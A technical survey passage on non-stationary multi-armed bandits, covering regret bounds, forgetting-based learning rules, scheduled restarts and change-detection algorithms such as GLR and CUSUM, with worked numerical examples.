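Regret grows as √T with a few changes but as T^(2/3) with a fixed budget, because a fixed budget also allows many small changes, and more of them as the run gets longer. The opponent in this example uses about 79 batches. Putting N = 79 into √(KNT) gives about 12,600 again, so the two bounds agree.

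*Variance-Aware Non-Stationary Bandits* (Zhang, 2026) shows how the unavoidable loss depends on noise. Let Q be the sum over all trials of the largest variance that any arm's reward has on that trial. If V is at least 1, the unavoidable loss is of order (KQVT)^(1/3) + √(KVT), up to a logarithmic factor and never more than T. The first term is the loss from following the averages through noise, and the second is the loss from checking neglected arms. In the example with a million trials, the first term is about 7,900 if the rewards are as noisy as rewards between 0 and 1 can be, and the second is about 1,400 even without noise.

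All these losses grow more slowly than T, so the loss per trial shrinks as the run gets longer. This stops being true when changes keep coming at a constant rate. Suppose the arms at 0.8 and 0.2 swap with probability 2% before every trial. Even an agent that knew which arm was best on the previous trial would be wrong on at least 2% of trials, because it can't know about a swap that has just happened. It would lose at least 0.02 × 0.6 = 0.012 per trial for as long as it plays. Arms that drift at a steady pace also cause a lasting loss per trial, because the agent's information keeps going out of date. Every learner's total regret on such tasks grows in proportion to T, so the sensible score is the loss per trial.

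Rarer changes make the loss per trial smaller. Garivier and Moulines (2008), in *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems*, analyse a version of UCB that uses only recent rewards. If rewards change at rate r per trial, its share of wrong choices is at most of order √(−r log r). This bound falls about sevenfold when changes become a hundred times rarer, from one in 100 trials to one in 10,000.

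### Why doing very well without changes is costly

The √(KT) bound applies to the hardest stationary tasks, where the arms are almost equally good. If one arm is clearly better, UCB's regret grows only about as fast as log T. Garivier and Moulines show what an agent gives up to get such low regret.

Suppose an agent has expected regret R on a task of T pulls whose odds never change. The task is then altered by dividing the run into periods, picking one at random, and making an inferior arm the best one during that period only. The agent's expected regret on the altered task is at least C × T/R, where C depends on the odds but not on T. An agent with a low R pulls the inferior arm only a few times. If there are many periods, most contain almost none of those pulls, so the agent will probably miss an improvement in that arm during one of them.

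The theorem applies only if the expected number of times the agent pulls the inferior arm when nothing changes falls within a certain range. In a run of 100,000 trials, that range is about 9 to 30,000 pulls if the arm's reward probability rises from 0.2 to 0.8 during the chosen period. The theorem's constant C looks too large, because the last line of the proof has two factors below 1 that are missing from the theorem's statement. Including them would shrink C by a factor of up to 2.4 without changing how the bound depends on T and R.

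Jones and colleagues prove a simpler version, from a textbook by Lattimore and Szepesvári, for two arms whose rewards have normally distributed noise with a variance of 1. If an agent's regret R on a stationary task grows more slowly than the number of trials T, then for large enough T there is a task with at most two change points on which its regret is at least T/(22R). Over a million trials, this minimum is about 900 for an agent with R = 50 and about 90 for one with R = 500. The product of the two regrets is at least T/22, so in a run of this length at least one of them must be 213 or more.

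*Fooling Algorithms in Non-Stationary Bandits using Belief Inertia* (Mendelson and Tadmor, 2025) gives a small example of how UCB can miss a change in rewards. One arm always gives 0.5 and the other always gives 0, so UCB pulls the second arm only about ln T times in T trials. Suppose it pulls that arm 12 times in 100,000 trials. Then at some point it must go about 7,700 trials in a row without pulling it. If the second arm starts giving 1 at the beginning of that stretch, UCB keeps collecting 0.5 and earns about 3,800 less than it could have before it pulls that arm again.

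The trade-off between checks and delay exists even without noise and even for a well-informed agent. Zhang studies agents that know the starting value of every arm, know that at most one arm will improve, and know by how much. With two arms, such an agent can do little more than check the other arm with some probability p on each trial. In 100,000 trials, p = 0.0001 gives about 10 checks and a typical delay of 10,000 trials before the agent notices the improvement. With p = 0.001 there are about 100 checks and a delay of 1,000 trials, and with p = 0.003 both numbers are roughly 300. Zhang proves that no policy can improve on this trade-off by more than a constant factor. Raising p further doesn't help here, because the extra checks lose more reward than the shorter delay saves.

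Mendelson and Tadmor also prove that some classical algorithms do much worse than the trade-off requires. For every value of ε, there is a task with a single change on which epsilon-greedy with sample averages loses at least T/8. If ε is tiny, the agent takes too long to try the new best arm. If ε is larger, it tries the arm, but its sample averages adjust too slowly. An agent can avoid this by restarting, which means discarding its record from time to time, but it then does worse when nothing changes. Mendelson and Tadmor show that any algorithm that restarts d times loses at least √(KdT)/20 on some stationary task, compared with √(KT)/20 for algorithms in general.

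The trade-off still allows an agent to be reasonably good in both situations, with regret of order √T whether or not there is a change. For rewards without noise, Qian and Wei built an algorithm that reaches the best possible order for both static and dynamic regret if it knows the number of changes in advance. Checking neglected arms loses some reward, but if one of them has become good, the agent earns more than the best fixed arm would have, which makes up for the loss. This result requires the reward schedule to be fixed in advance. If an opponent can take the good arm away as soon as the agent finds it, the agent may be unable to make up the loss, and no algorithm achieves the best order for both kinds of regret.

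### What to compare a score with

Dynamic regret measures how much less reward a learner earns than an agent that always knows the best arm. No learner can always know this, so judging whether a regret of 6 per block is good or bad requires other reference points too.

The simplest baseline is random choice. With arms that give a reward with probability 0.8 and 0.2 and blocks of 50 trials, random choice earns an average of 25 rewards per block and a perfect agent earns 40. An agent that earns 34 gets 85% of the maximum but covers only 60% of the distance from chance to the maximum. These two percentages differ more when random choice earns a larger share of the maximum. In the four-armed random walk of Daw and colleagues, random choice averages about 50 points per trial and always choosing the best machine averages about 66. A person who averages 60 gets 91% of the maximum but covers about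 62% of the distance from chance.

Running an algorithm designed for fixed reward probabilities, such as UCB or epsilon-greedy with sample averages, tests whether a task requires adaptation. If the algorithm scores as well as the agents under study, the changes were too small or too rare to matter. Jones and colleagues ran UCB on a task in which all the reward moved from one arm to the other halfway through. UCB soon corrected its estimate for the arm that had become good, but not for the one that had become bad, and its regret kept rising.

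Comparing other agents with one that is told when each change happens, but not the new odds, separates the rewards lost in noticing changes from those lost in relearning. Suppose that in the 50-trial blocks this informed agent tries each arm four times after every reversal and then stays with the one that gave more rewards. It loses about 3.2 rewards per block, 2.4 from trying the worse arm and the rest from picking the wrong arm in 3% of blocks. By this standard, relearning accounts for about half of the 6 rewards that the agents in the table lose. If the informed agent also knew that the arms swap, it would lose nothing.

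An ideal Bayesian learner knows the true rules of the task and uses them to calculate the exact probability that each arm is the better one. Suppose the better arm gives a reward with probability 0.8 and the other with probability 0.2, and the arms swap with probability 2% before each trial. After a long series of rewards from arm A, the learner puts the chance that A is still the better arm at 97%. One failure lowers this to 89%, a second to 65% and a third to 33%, so it switches after three failures in a row. No learner could do better on average on this task, even though staying with A after the first two failures might look rigid. If swaps were more frequent, the ideal learner would switch sooner.

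This learner is ideal only among agents with the same knowledge. A participant who hasn't been told the odds or the swap rate has to learn them too, and will do worse for reasons unrelated to adaptation. If each arm changes independently, the Bayesian learner also has to plan when to check the other arms, as in Whittle's restless bandits.

For some purposes, the best arm is the wrong standard. Zhang, Zhu and Xie (2026), in *On the Peril of (Even a Little) Nonstationarity in Satisficing Regret Minimization*, repeat the criticism that dynamic regret pushes designers towards algorithms that explore too much. They count only the shortfall below a "good enough" level set in advance. If the level is 0.7, an agent that stays on an arm at 0.75 loses nothing when another arm rises to 0.8. This lower standard makes the task much easier. If some arm is always above the level and the odds never change,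 the total loss can stay below a constant however long the run is. With L stretches of constant odds and known change points, the loss is of order L. If the agent doesn't know when the changes come, it has to detect them, and the loss grows as L log T, where T is the length of the run, even with a single change.

People are a natural reference for language models and other agents meant to behave like people, but they do not set an upper limit on performance. In the comparison by Wang and colleagues, people kept choosing the old arm for an average of 2.9 trials after a reversal, far fewer than any of the three language models. But when the order of the odds was random, one model lost slightly less reward than people in the trials after a change. People also switched arms after about half of their failures, more often than the models did. The ideal learner described above usually stays with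 the same arm after a single failure, so a lower lose-shift rate than people's can reflect either rigidity or better judgment, depending on how often the odds change.

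## Learning rules that forget old rewards

An agent can adapt to changing rewards without testing for changes if it gives old rewards less weight or drops them after a while. Every rule of this kind has a parameter that sets how far back the agent's memory reaches. An agent with a short memory responds quickly to a change, but its estimates are noisier because they average over fewer rewards.

### What a short memory costs

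The delta rule, Q := Q + a(r − Q), shows this compromise most simply. Suppose an arm's odds stay fixed and its single rewards have a standard deviation of σ. Each update keeps a share 1 − a of the old estimate's error and adds a share a of the new reward's noise, so the variance v of the estimate settles where

v = (1 − a)²v + a²σ²

Solving this gives a typical error of σ√(a/(2 − a)). A sample average over n pulls has a typical error of σ/√n, so the delta rule is as precise as an average of (2 − a)/a rewards. For an arm that gives a reward with probability 0.8 (σ = 0.4), precision and speed compare as follows:

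| Learning rate a | Typical error | As precise as an average of | Pulls to get halfway to a new value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.23 | 3 rewards | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 19 rewards | 7 |
| 0.01 | 0.03 | 199 rewards | 69 |

When the learning rate a is small, halving the error means dividing a by four, which makes the agent adjust about four times more slowly. At a = 0.5, a single failure lowers the estimate from 0.8 to 0.4. If the agent's estimate for the other arm is 0.5, it will then leave the better arm.

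The delta rule also leaves the estimate unchanged for an arm the agent has stopped choosing, as in the earlier example of a swap. The UCB versions below address this by giving old rewards from such arms less weight or none.

### Discounted and sliding-window UCB

Kocsis and Szepesvári proposed discounted UCB, and Garivier and Moulines analysed it alongside a sliding-window version of their own. In discounted UCB, the agent keeps two numbers for each arm: S(k), a sum of its rewards, and M(k), a count of its pulls. On every trial it multiplies all these numbers by a discount factor γ slightly below 1, then adds the new reward to S and 1 to M for the arm it has just pulled. It next pulls the arm with the largest value of

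S(k)/M(k) + 2√(ξ ln M / M(k))

Here M is the sum of all the M(k), rewards lie between 0 and 1, and ξ is a constant of about 1/2. While an arm is not chosen, its S(k) and M(k) shrink by the same factor, so its estimate S(k)/M(k) stays the same while its bonus grows. M approaches 1/(1 − γ), which serves as the memory length in trials. A reward loses half its weight after about ln 2/(1 − γ) trials.

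With γ = 0.9975, the memory is 400 trials long and its half-life is about 277 trials. Suppose two arms give rewards with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, and the agent's estimates match them. The bonus then makes the agent choose the worse arm on about one trial in 20 throughout the run, which lowers the expected reward by 0.03 per trial.

In sliding-window UCB, the agent uses only the last τ trials. It pulls the arm with the largest value of

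(average reward of arm k in the window) + √(ξ ln τ / n(k))

where n(k) is the number of times it pulled arm k within the window. With τ = 680 and the same two arms, the agent keeps about eight pulls of the worse arm in its window. When the oldest of them drops out, the bonus jumps and the agent pulls that arm again, so it checks on about one trial in 85. It checks less often than the discounted version mainly because Garivier and Moulines give the discounted version a bonus twice as large.

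If the two arms swap, the agent reacts long before all 680 trials have left the window. After about 35 trials, the average for the old arm has fallen far enough for the agent to try the other arm. The estimate for that arm is based on only eight pulls, so two or three rewards are usually enough to keep the agent there.

A sliding window makes the agent store its last τ choices and rewards, whereas discounting needs only two numbers per arm. *ParetoBandit* (2026), a system that distributes requests among language models, also saves computation by updating an arm's numbers only when it picks that arm, multiplying them by γ raised to the number of requests since the last update. Its designers thought uncertainty about idle arms grew too slowly under discounting, so they added a separate mechanism to raise it.

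Chen (2025), in *An Empirical Comparison of Forgetting Mechanisms for UCB-based Algorithms*, gave each arm its own window, so that rewards from a frequently chosen arm can't displace the few rewards from a rarely chosen one. But the reward count for a rarely chosen arm then never falls, so the agent can miss an improvement in that arm as easily as with plain UCB.

### Thompson sampling with forgetting

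Thompson sampling, which comes from Thompson's 1933 paper, explores through random draws instead of a bonus. For each arm, the agent keeps a probability distribution over what the arm's average reward might be. On each trial, it draws one random value from every distribution and pulls the arm with the highest draw. An arm the agent knows little about has a wide distribution, so its draw is sometimes the highest.

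*Further Optimal Regret Bounds for Thompson Sampling* (2012) describes the usual version of Thompson sampling for rewards of 0 or 1. The agent starts with the distribution Beta(1, 1) for each arm, which treats every average between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After S rewards and F failures, the distribution is Beta(S + 1, F + 1), which narrows with more pulls. If arm A has given 80 rewards in 100 pulls and arm B one reward in five, the agent draws a higher value for B than for A, and so pulls B, about once in 400 trials. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (2017) points out that this exploration gradually stops as the agent settles on an arm, which is a disadvantage if the rewards can change.

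Raj and Kalyani introduced a discounted version in *Taming Non-stationary Bandits* (2017). On every trial, the agent multiplies S and F by γ for every arm, then adds the latest result to the arm it pulled. With γ = 0.99, an arm that is pulled on every trial and gives a reward 80% of the time settles at S = 80 and F = 20. Its distribution is then as narrow as it would be after 100 pulls without discounting, and doesn't get any narrower. If the agent stops pulling an arm, S and F shrink towards zero and the distribution returns to Beta(1, 1). If they reached zero, the arm's draw would be higher than A's on about one trial in five, so the agent tries the arm again long before then.

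Qi, Wang and Zhu (2023), in *Discounted Thompson Sampling for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems*, use normal distributions instead. The draw for arm k has mean S(k)/M(k), the discounted average, and standard deviation 1/√M(k), which is capped to prevent extreme draws for arms not tried recently. They observe that this amounts to discounted UCB with a random bonus in place of a fixed one. Fiandri, Metelli and Trovò (2024), in *Sliding-Window Thompson Sampling for Non-Stationary Settings*, analyse a sliding-window version of Thompson sampling, in which S and F count only the results of the last τ trials.

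### Scheduled restarts and minimum weights

Instead of forgetting a little on every trial, an agent can erase everything at fixed intervals. Besbes and colleagues do this in their algorithm Rexp3, which restarts an older algorithm called Exp3 every Δ trials:

1. Set the weight w(k) of every arm to 1.
2. On each trial, pull arm k with probability p(k) = (1 − ε)w(k)/W + ε/K, where W is the sum of all weights and ε is the share of purely random choices.
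3. Divide the reward by the probability p(k) of the arm just pulled to get R, and multiply that arm's weight by exp(εR/K). Leave the other weights alone.
4. After Δ trials, return to step 1.

The division in step 3 corrects for uneven sampling. If the agent pulls an arm on one trial in 50, each reward from it is multiplied by 50, so on average the arm's R is the same as if the agent had pulled it on every trial.

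The batch length depends on the variation budget V:

Δ = (K ln K)^(1/3) (T/V)^(2/3)

Suppose two arms with reward probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 swap ten times in 100,000 trials. These swaps use a budget of 6, for which the formula gives batches of about 730 trials and a matching ε of about 3.3%. With these values, the better arm's weight takes about 230 trials, nearly a third of the batch, to grow to ten times the other's. The agent has to relearn this in all 137 batches, although the arms swap only ten times.

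EXP3.S, which Auer and colleagues published in 2002, avoids restarts by keeping a minimum weight on every arm. It follows the same steps as Exp3, but after each trial the agent also adds a tiny share of the total weight W, usually eW/(KT) with e ≈ 2.718, to every arm. Plain Exp3, like a sample average, adjusts more slowly the longer the odds have been stable. With the settings that Garivier and Moulines quote for ten changes in 100,000 trials, the minimum weight in EXP3.S lets a neglected arm catch up in roughly 500 trials, however long the odds were stable before the swap.

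### Choosing the length of the memory

Garivier and Moulines derive the window length from a bound on the number of wrong pulls. For a sliding window, the bound grows with the sum of two terms:

T ln τ / τ + Nτ

where N is the number of change points. The first term comes from checking, since the agent needs on the order of ln τ pulls of each worse arm in every window. The second comes from the changes, because for τ trials after each one the window still holds outdated rewards. The two are about equal when τ is √(T ln T / N), which is about 340 trials for T = 100,000 and N = 10. Garivier and Moulines recommend twice this length, about 680.

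For discounted UCB, they recommend γ = 1 − √(N/T)/4, which gives 0.9975 in the same example, a memory of 400 trials. For discounted Thompson sampling, Qi and colleagues recommend γ = 1 − √(N/T), which gives 0.99, a memory of 100 trials. The theory determines how the memory should grow with T/N, but it determines the length only to within a factor of several.

Differences in memory length can affect comparisons between algorithms. An example in *Non-Stationary Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits*, part of the documentation for the SMPyBandits simulation library, has 5,000 trials and four changes. Its sliding-window rule uses a formula that gives a window of about 185 trials, but its discounting rule uses a factor of 0.95, which gives a memory of 20 trials. A difference in regret between the two rules could then come from the ninefold difference in memory rather than the way they forget.

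If changes occur at a constant rate r per trial, the memory should not grow with the length of the run. Garivier and Moulines suggest a window of 2√(−ln r / r) in this case. When r = 0.02, changes are 50 trials apart on average and the window is 28 trials. Their formula for the discount factor also gives a memory of 28 trials.

All of these formulas need the number or rate of changes in advance, and Huang and colleagues object that this may not be known in practice. An agent that assumes too many changes has too short a memory and keeps exploring arms it should have ruled out, while one that assumes too few acts on outdated rewards for too long. If ln τ is replaced by ln T, using √(T ln T / N) with a guess for N that is ten times too high or too low raises the sum of the checking and change terms by about 74%.

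For Rexp3, underestimating how much rewards will vary is worse than overestimating it. Besbes and colleagues show that its regret bound grows with the larger of V^(1/3) and A/V^(2/3), where V is the assumed variation and A the actual one. A guess ten times too high makes the bound about 2.2 times larger, and one ten times too low makes it about 4.6 times larger. A low guess makes batches too long, which adds regret in proportion to their length, while the regret added by shorter batches grows only with the square root of the number of restarts.

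Fiandri and colleagues tried windows from about nine to about 5,700 trials long on a task with ten arms, three change points and 50,000 trials. The shortest window could not include a pull of every arm, and the agent kept exploring. The version with Beta distributions did best with a window of about 2,900 trials, the length that theory suggested. The version with normal distributions, which explores more, did best with the longest window.

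Besbes and colleagues also propose a way to avoid guessing the amount of variation. They run several copies of EXP3.S that each assume a different amount, and a master algorithm learns from the rewards which copy to follow. In their simulations, regret grew about as fast as with the right guess, though from a higher starting level. They have no proof that this works in general.

### What the guarantees cover

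With the recommended settings, the regret of sliding-window UCB is at most of order √(NT ln T), and that of discounted UCB is at most of order √(NT) ln T. Both bounds are close to the unavoidable loss of order √(KNT) described earlier, but their constants contain 1/Δ², where Δ is the smallest lead the best arm ever has over the arm in question. In the example with 100,000 trials and ten changes, the bound for sliding-window UCB (with ξ = 0.6) is about 15,300 wrong pulls if Δ is 0.6. If Δ is 0.05, the bound is about 930,000, which gives no guarantee because it exceeds the number of trials.

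Mendelson and Tadmor show that this weakness does not just come from a loose proof. In runs with at most one change, every window length fails on some task. With a short window, the hard task has fixed rewards and a best arm whose lead is about √(K ln τ/τ). The bonuses are large compared with this lead, so the agent spends a fixed share of every window on worse arms before it pulls the best one.

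In the hard task, all arms give 0 at first, so the agent pulls them equally often. Then one arm rises to 1 and the others to a small positive value. If the agent happens to try one of the others first, the small reward raises its estimate for that arm above its estimates for the arms that still show only zeros. An agent with a long window then stays with that arm until the old zeros start to leave the window, and its loss on this task grows in proportion to the window length τ.

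Whatever its window, sliding-window UCB has a regret of at least (K ln T)^(1/3) T^(2/3)/20 (or T/20, if that is smaller) on one of these tasks. EXP3.S does not need the best arm to lead by a minimum amount, and for a single change its regret is at most of order √(KT ln(KT)), which grows more slowly. EXP3.S is therefore better in the long run, but for two arms the lower bound proved for sliding-window UCB exceeds the upper bound proved for EXP3.S only after more than a trillion trials. In the small simulations of Garivier and Moulines, which had at most 10,000 trials in the abrupt case, sliding-window UCB had less regret than EXP3.S.

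EXP3.S loses at most 2√(e − 1) × √(KT(N ln(KT) + e)) expected rewards compared with always choosing the best arm, for any rewards between 0 and 1, as long as the best arm changes at most N times. For two arms, 100,000 trials and ten changes, this is about 13,100 rewards, while random choice between arms at 0.8 and 0.2 would lose 30,000. For a variation budget V, the loss of Rexp3 is at most of order (KV ln K)^(1/3) T^(2/3), which matches the lower bound except for the factor involving ln K.

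The guarantee for discounted Thompson sampling is much less informative. Qi and colleagues bound the number of wrong pulls by a constant times √(NT)(ln T)², but the constant contains e^25, about 72 billion. The bound is therefore far larger than the number of trials in any run that could be simulated. The result shows how the loss grows in the very long run, but only experiments can show whether the algorithm works at ordinary lengths.

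Recent theory extends forgetting to bandits whose arms have numerical features, so a pull of one arm also gives the agent information about others. *Revisiting Weighted Strategy for Non-stationary Parametric Bandits and MDPs* (2026) finds that a smaller γ again reduces the bias from old data but increases the variance. *Nonstationary Generalized Linear Bandits with Discounted Online Mirror Descent* (2026) presents a discounted method whose memory and computation per trial do not grow with the length of the run. Its regret grows as T^(3/4) under drift and T^(2/3) under abrupt changes, if the amount of change stays fixed.

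### Where forgetting helps and where it wastes information

Forgetting suits steady drift, because every reward then goes out of date at the same rate. In the four-armed random walk of Daw and colleagues, an agent that keeps pulling one arm tracks its average best with a learning rate of about 0.5. If the random steps were ten times smaller, the best rate would be about 0.05. An agent that knows how the averages drift doesn't need a separate forgetting rule. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Nonstationary Bandit Learning* (2023) explains that Thompson sampling with a correct model of the drift forgets implicitly, because under that model old rewards carry little information about the present average.

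The best window of recent rewards to learn from can still depend on details of the task that the agent doesn't know. *Thompson Sampling-like Algorithms for Stochastic Rising Bandits* (2025), which studies arms whose rewards only increase, finds that the best window differs between tasks. It recommends a short window for tasks that look hard and a longer one for those that look easy.

When changes are rare, an agent with a fixed-length memory discards rewards that are still valid. With ten evenly spaced changes in 100,000 trials, the odds of reward stay the same for about 9,000 trials at a time, but a window of 680 trials holds less than a tenth of those. The agent has to keep pulling worse arms to replace the data it discards.

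In Chen's runs of 100,000 trials, with fixed rewards taken from film ratings and shopping data, the regret of discounted UCB kept growing at a steady rate to the end. Chen calls this a fundamental learning failure, but any algorithm with a fixed memory should show the same growth, and the extra regret was small. On the film ratings, discounted UCB had an average regret of 5,289 and plain UCB 4,718, a difference of about one standard deviation across only three runs. Sliding-window UCB had a regret of 1,525. With fixed rewards, forgetting can't give an agent better information than plain UCB has, so this advantage probably came from differences in how much the algorithms explored.

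Forgetting also discards useful data when earlier reward probabilities return. For this case, Alsomali and colleagues keep a separate learner for each regime. *BAM* (2022) describes a more flexible approach in which the agent selects which past observations to use, so it can use old data again when they become relevant.

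## Learning rules that detect a change and start again

Forgetting rules discard old rewards whether or not anything has changed. An agent can instead keep a record of all its rewards until a statistical test, called a change detector, shows that an arm's recent rewards no longer fit its earlier ones. The agent then erases its records and starts learning again. If changes are rare, the agent loses little valid information, but it depends on the test to detect the changes that matter.

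### The general procedure

Huang and colleagues describe a procedure, the detection augmented bandit (DAB), that combines almost any algorithm for fixed rewards with almost any detector:

1. At regular intervals, pull every arm once in turn. These scheduled pulls are called forced exploration.
2. On all other trials, pull the arm that the stationary algorithm (UCB, for example) chooses.
3. Add every reward to the detector's record for that arm. Add it to the stationary algorithm's record only if that algorithm chose the pull.
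4. Run the detector on the arm just pulled. If it signals a change, erase the records of all arms and start again.

The separate records in step 3 let Huang and colleagues use the known regret bound for UCB unchanged in their proof, because that bound assumes that UCB chooses all the pulls it learns from. Besson, Kaufmann and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Change-Point Detection for Tackling Piecewise-Stationary Bandits*, had already built an algorithm of this kind, GLR-klUCB, which learns from both its chosen pulls and the forced ones. Its stationary part, klUCB, is a version of UCB with a more precise bonus for rewards between 0 and 1.

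Step 4 also erases valid records of arms that did not change. Besson and colleagues tested both a full reset and a reset of only the arm that triggered the alarm, and both did well in their simulations. Huang and colleagues prefer the full reset because an agent doesn't know in advance whether changes tend to affect one arm or all of them. Their agent also doesn't wait to see whether the best arm has changed, because finding that out takes about as long as learning from scratch.

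### The likelihood-ratio test

The generalized likelihood ratio (GLR) test compares two explanations of an arm's record. Either all n rewards came from a distribution with the same average, or the average changed after the first s of them. For every possible s, the test computes how much more probable the rewards are under the second explanation, using the best-fitting averages in both cases. For normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ, the logarithm of this ratio is

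G(s) = (s(n − s)/n) × (m₁ − m₂)² / (2σ²)

where m₁ is the average of the first s rewards and m₂ the average of the rest. The detector raises an alarm when the largest G(s) reaches a threshold. The factor s(n − s)/n is small if either part is short, so a difference that rests on a few rewards counts for little.

In their simulations, Huang and colleagues set the threshold to ln(4n^(3/2)/δ), where δ controls the chance of a false alarm and equals 1/√T. The threshold rises with n because a longer record offers more chances for a false alarm.

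Suppose an arm gives 80 rewards in 100 pulls, and its reward probability then drops from 0.8 to 0.2. With σ = 0.5 and T = 100,000, G reaches the threshold of about 14.4 after about 25 more pulls if rewards come in their expected proportions. Smaller changes take longer to detect. With 1,000 earlier pulls, a drop to 0.2 still takes about 25 pulls, but a drop to 0.5 takes about 109. With only 100 earlier pulls, the expected G for the drop to 0.5 never reaches the threshold, so an alarm would depend on chance.

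Huang and colleagues use a much higher threshold in their proof, about 57 in the first example, but found it too cautious in practice. The proof also requires δ to be smaller than 1/T, so the guarantee does not cover the settings they simulated.

Besson and colleagues chose the GLR test because it does not require knowing in advance how large the changes will be. The test takes a lot of computation because it has to consider every possible split of a growing record. To save time, Huang and colleagues ran it only every ten trials and considered splits only at every fifth reward.

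### Two simpler detectors

Liu, Lee and Shroff (2017), in *A Change-Detection based Framework for Piecewise-stationary Multi-Armed Bandit Problem*, use a cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, in their algorithm CUSUM-UCB. The agent takes the average u of an arm's first M rewards as a baseline. It then keeps two running sums, one for rises and one for falls. After each new reward r, the sum for falls becomes

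g := max(0, g + u − r − ε)

where ε is a small allowance for noise. The agent resets the arm when either sum reaches a threshold h.

If u = 0.8 and ε = 0.1, a reward lowers g by 0.3 and a failure raises it by 0.7. While the arm's reward probability stays at 0.8, g tends to fall by 0.1 per pull and remains near zero. If the probability drops to 0.2, g grows by an average of 0.5 per pull and reaches a threshold of 10 after about 20 pulls.

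This test takes little computation, but the designer has to choose M, ε and h. The guarantee assumes that every change is at least 3ε and that the designer knows a suitable ε. Also, with M = 20, the baseline is off by more than 0.1 about one time in six, and one of the sums then drifts upwards until it triggers a false alarm.

M-UCB, from *Nearly Optimal Adaptive Procedure with Change Detection for Piecewise-Stationary Bandit* (2018), tests for changes using only an arm's last w rewards. It compares the average of the older half with that of the newer half and resets all arms if the two differ by more than a threshold. With w = 100 and a threshold of 0.3, it also detects the drop from 0.8 to 0.2 after about 25 pulls. But after a drop of 0.2, the expected difference peaks at 0.2 after 50 pulls, then shrinks to zero over the next 50 as the old rewards leave the window. If the test misses the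 change in that time, it will never detect it, whereas the GLR test can still detect it as more rewards come in.

### Why neglected arms need forced pulls

As shown earlier, UCB pulls a clearly worse arm only about ln T times in T trials. Huang and colleagues point out that the GLR test also needs on the order of ln T rewards to detect a change, so without forced exploration the agent might need a number of trials proportional to T to notice that a poor arm has become the best.

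Besson and colleagues mention two kinds of task in which forced exploration is unnecessary. In one, all arms change at the same moments, so the agent can detect every change from the arm it is using. In the other, arms can only get worse, so a neglected arm can't have improved.

The right share of trials for forced exploration, α, follows from the same balance between checks and delay as before. Each of the K arms gets a forced pull every K/α trials, and the detector needs about ln T of them to notice a change, so for N changes the two costs are equal when α = √(KN ln T / T). Because the agent doesn't know N, Huang and colleagues replace it with the number of stretches so far, j, which is one more than the number of alarms:

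α_j = 0.05 × √(jK ln T / T)

For five arms and T = 100,000, this gives α₁ = 0.0012, which forces the agent to pull each arm once every 4,168 trials, or about 24 times over the whole run if there are no alarms. After nine alarms, whether real or false, the interval shrinks to about 1,320 trials.

In the earlier example, the GLR test needed about 25 pulls to detect even a very large change. At one pull every 4,168 trials, this would take longer than the whole run of 100,000 trials, so forced exploration alone can hardly reveal that a neglected arm has improved. In practice, the agent mostly relies on changes in the arm it is using and on UCB's own occasional pulls of the others.

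Huang and colleagues tested this by switching forced exploration off in runs of 10 million trials, with about 126 changes per run. The average regret was 22,260 without forced exploration and 20,729 with it. The detector found almost the same number of changes either way (120.9 and 121.8), with the same average delay of 35 trials. They conclude that forced exploration is a useful safeguard in long runs. The evidence is weak, because they averaged over only 20 runs and the standard deviations of the regret were 6,533 and 3,531. If the two versions faced separate random sequences, the difference in average regret is smaller than its standard error. The larger spread without forced exploration is at least consistent with an occasional missed change that adds a lot of regret.

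Li and colleagues' agent makes forced pulls often just after each alarm, then less and less often. If one round of pulls starts u trials after the alarm, the next starts at about (√u + K/(2α))², where α is now a constant that the designer chooses. With five arms and α = 1, rounds start about 56 trials apart when 100 trials have passed since the alarm, and about 506 apart when 10,000 have passed. The reward lost to exploring grows with the square root of the length of each stretch, so this method needs neither the number of changes nor a running count of alarms.

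### When changes come too close together

The proofs for these algorithms require different amounts of time between changes. Liu, Lee and Shroff assume more than KM trials between changes, enough to collect the M baseline rewards from each arm. Huang and colleagues require each stretch to be long enough for the agent to notice the previous change and then collect enough rewards to detect the next one. Under their condition, in the example with five arms and 100,000 trials, a detector that needed 25 forced rewards from each arm would require a first stretch of about 104,000 trials, more than the whole task. The condition is realistic only for much larger T, where stretches must be of order √(T ln T), which limits the number of changes to order √(T/ln T).

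Huang and colleagues need this assumption because their proof treats one missed change as if it could ruin the rest of the run. In their simulations, however, the detector usually recovered after missing a change and caught a later one.

A learner that misses a change keeps its old data, which can make the next change harder to detect. Gafni and colleagues (2026) call this endogenous confounding, because the learner's own failure to discard old data causes the problem. Suppose a detector has 30 rewards from an arm averaging 0.8, followed by 10 averaging 0.2, and misses the drop. Its record now averages 0.65. If the arm's average then rises from 0.2 to 0.65, the averages before and after the rise are the same, so comparing them does not reveal the change. Missing this second change can in turn make a third harder to detect.

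They prove that a suitable threshold limits this problem. Their algorithm uses essentially the same statistic as the GLR test, with a threshold that rises slowly with the time since the last restart. Only a small or brief change can go undetected for long, and it can weaken the evidence for the next change only slightly, by an amount that grows at most logarithmically with the time since the restart.

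As a result, they need no assumption about the spacing or size of the changes. With S changes, the total squared error of their estimates is at most of order (S + 1) ln T for a given noise level and range of averages. No learner can do better than order (S + 1) ln(T/(S + 1)) in the worst case. This applies to a learner that estimates one changing average and sees a new observation on every trial, so it has no neglected arms. The slow growth also depends on squaring the errors. With absolute errors, they report that the unavoidable loss is at least of order √(ST), the same rate as regret in bandits.

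### Counting only the changes that matter

Several bandit algorithms need neither the spacing assumption nor advance knowledge of the number of changes. The first for any number of arms was AdSwitch, which Auer and colleagues published in 2019 after a version for two arms. Abbasi-Yadkori, György and Lazić (2022) explain in *A New Look at Dynamic Regret for Non-Stationary Stochastic Bandits* that an agent using AdSwitch keeps a list of arms that could still be the best and pulls them in turn. It removes an arm from the list once the rewards show that the arm is worse. It also checks the removed arms from time to time, and if it detects a change in any arm, it starts again with all arms on the list.

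For each check, the agent picks a size of change, ε, and pulls the arm about 1/ε² times, enough to notice a change of that size. It checks for small changes less often. In ArmSwitch, the modified version by Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues, the agent starts a check of size ε for a removed arm with probability ε√(j/(KT)) per trial, where j is again the number of the current stretch. With five arms and 100,000 trials, it initially checks for changes of 1/2 about every 1,400 trials and for changes of 1/16 about every 11,000. If an arm has become ε better than the one in use, the agent loses ε per trial until the next suitable check. The expected loss during the wait is about 707 rewards for either size.

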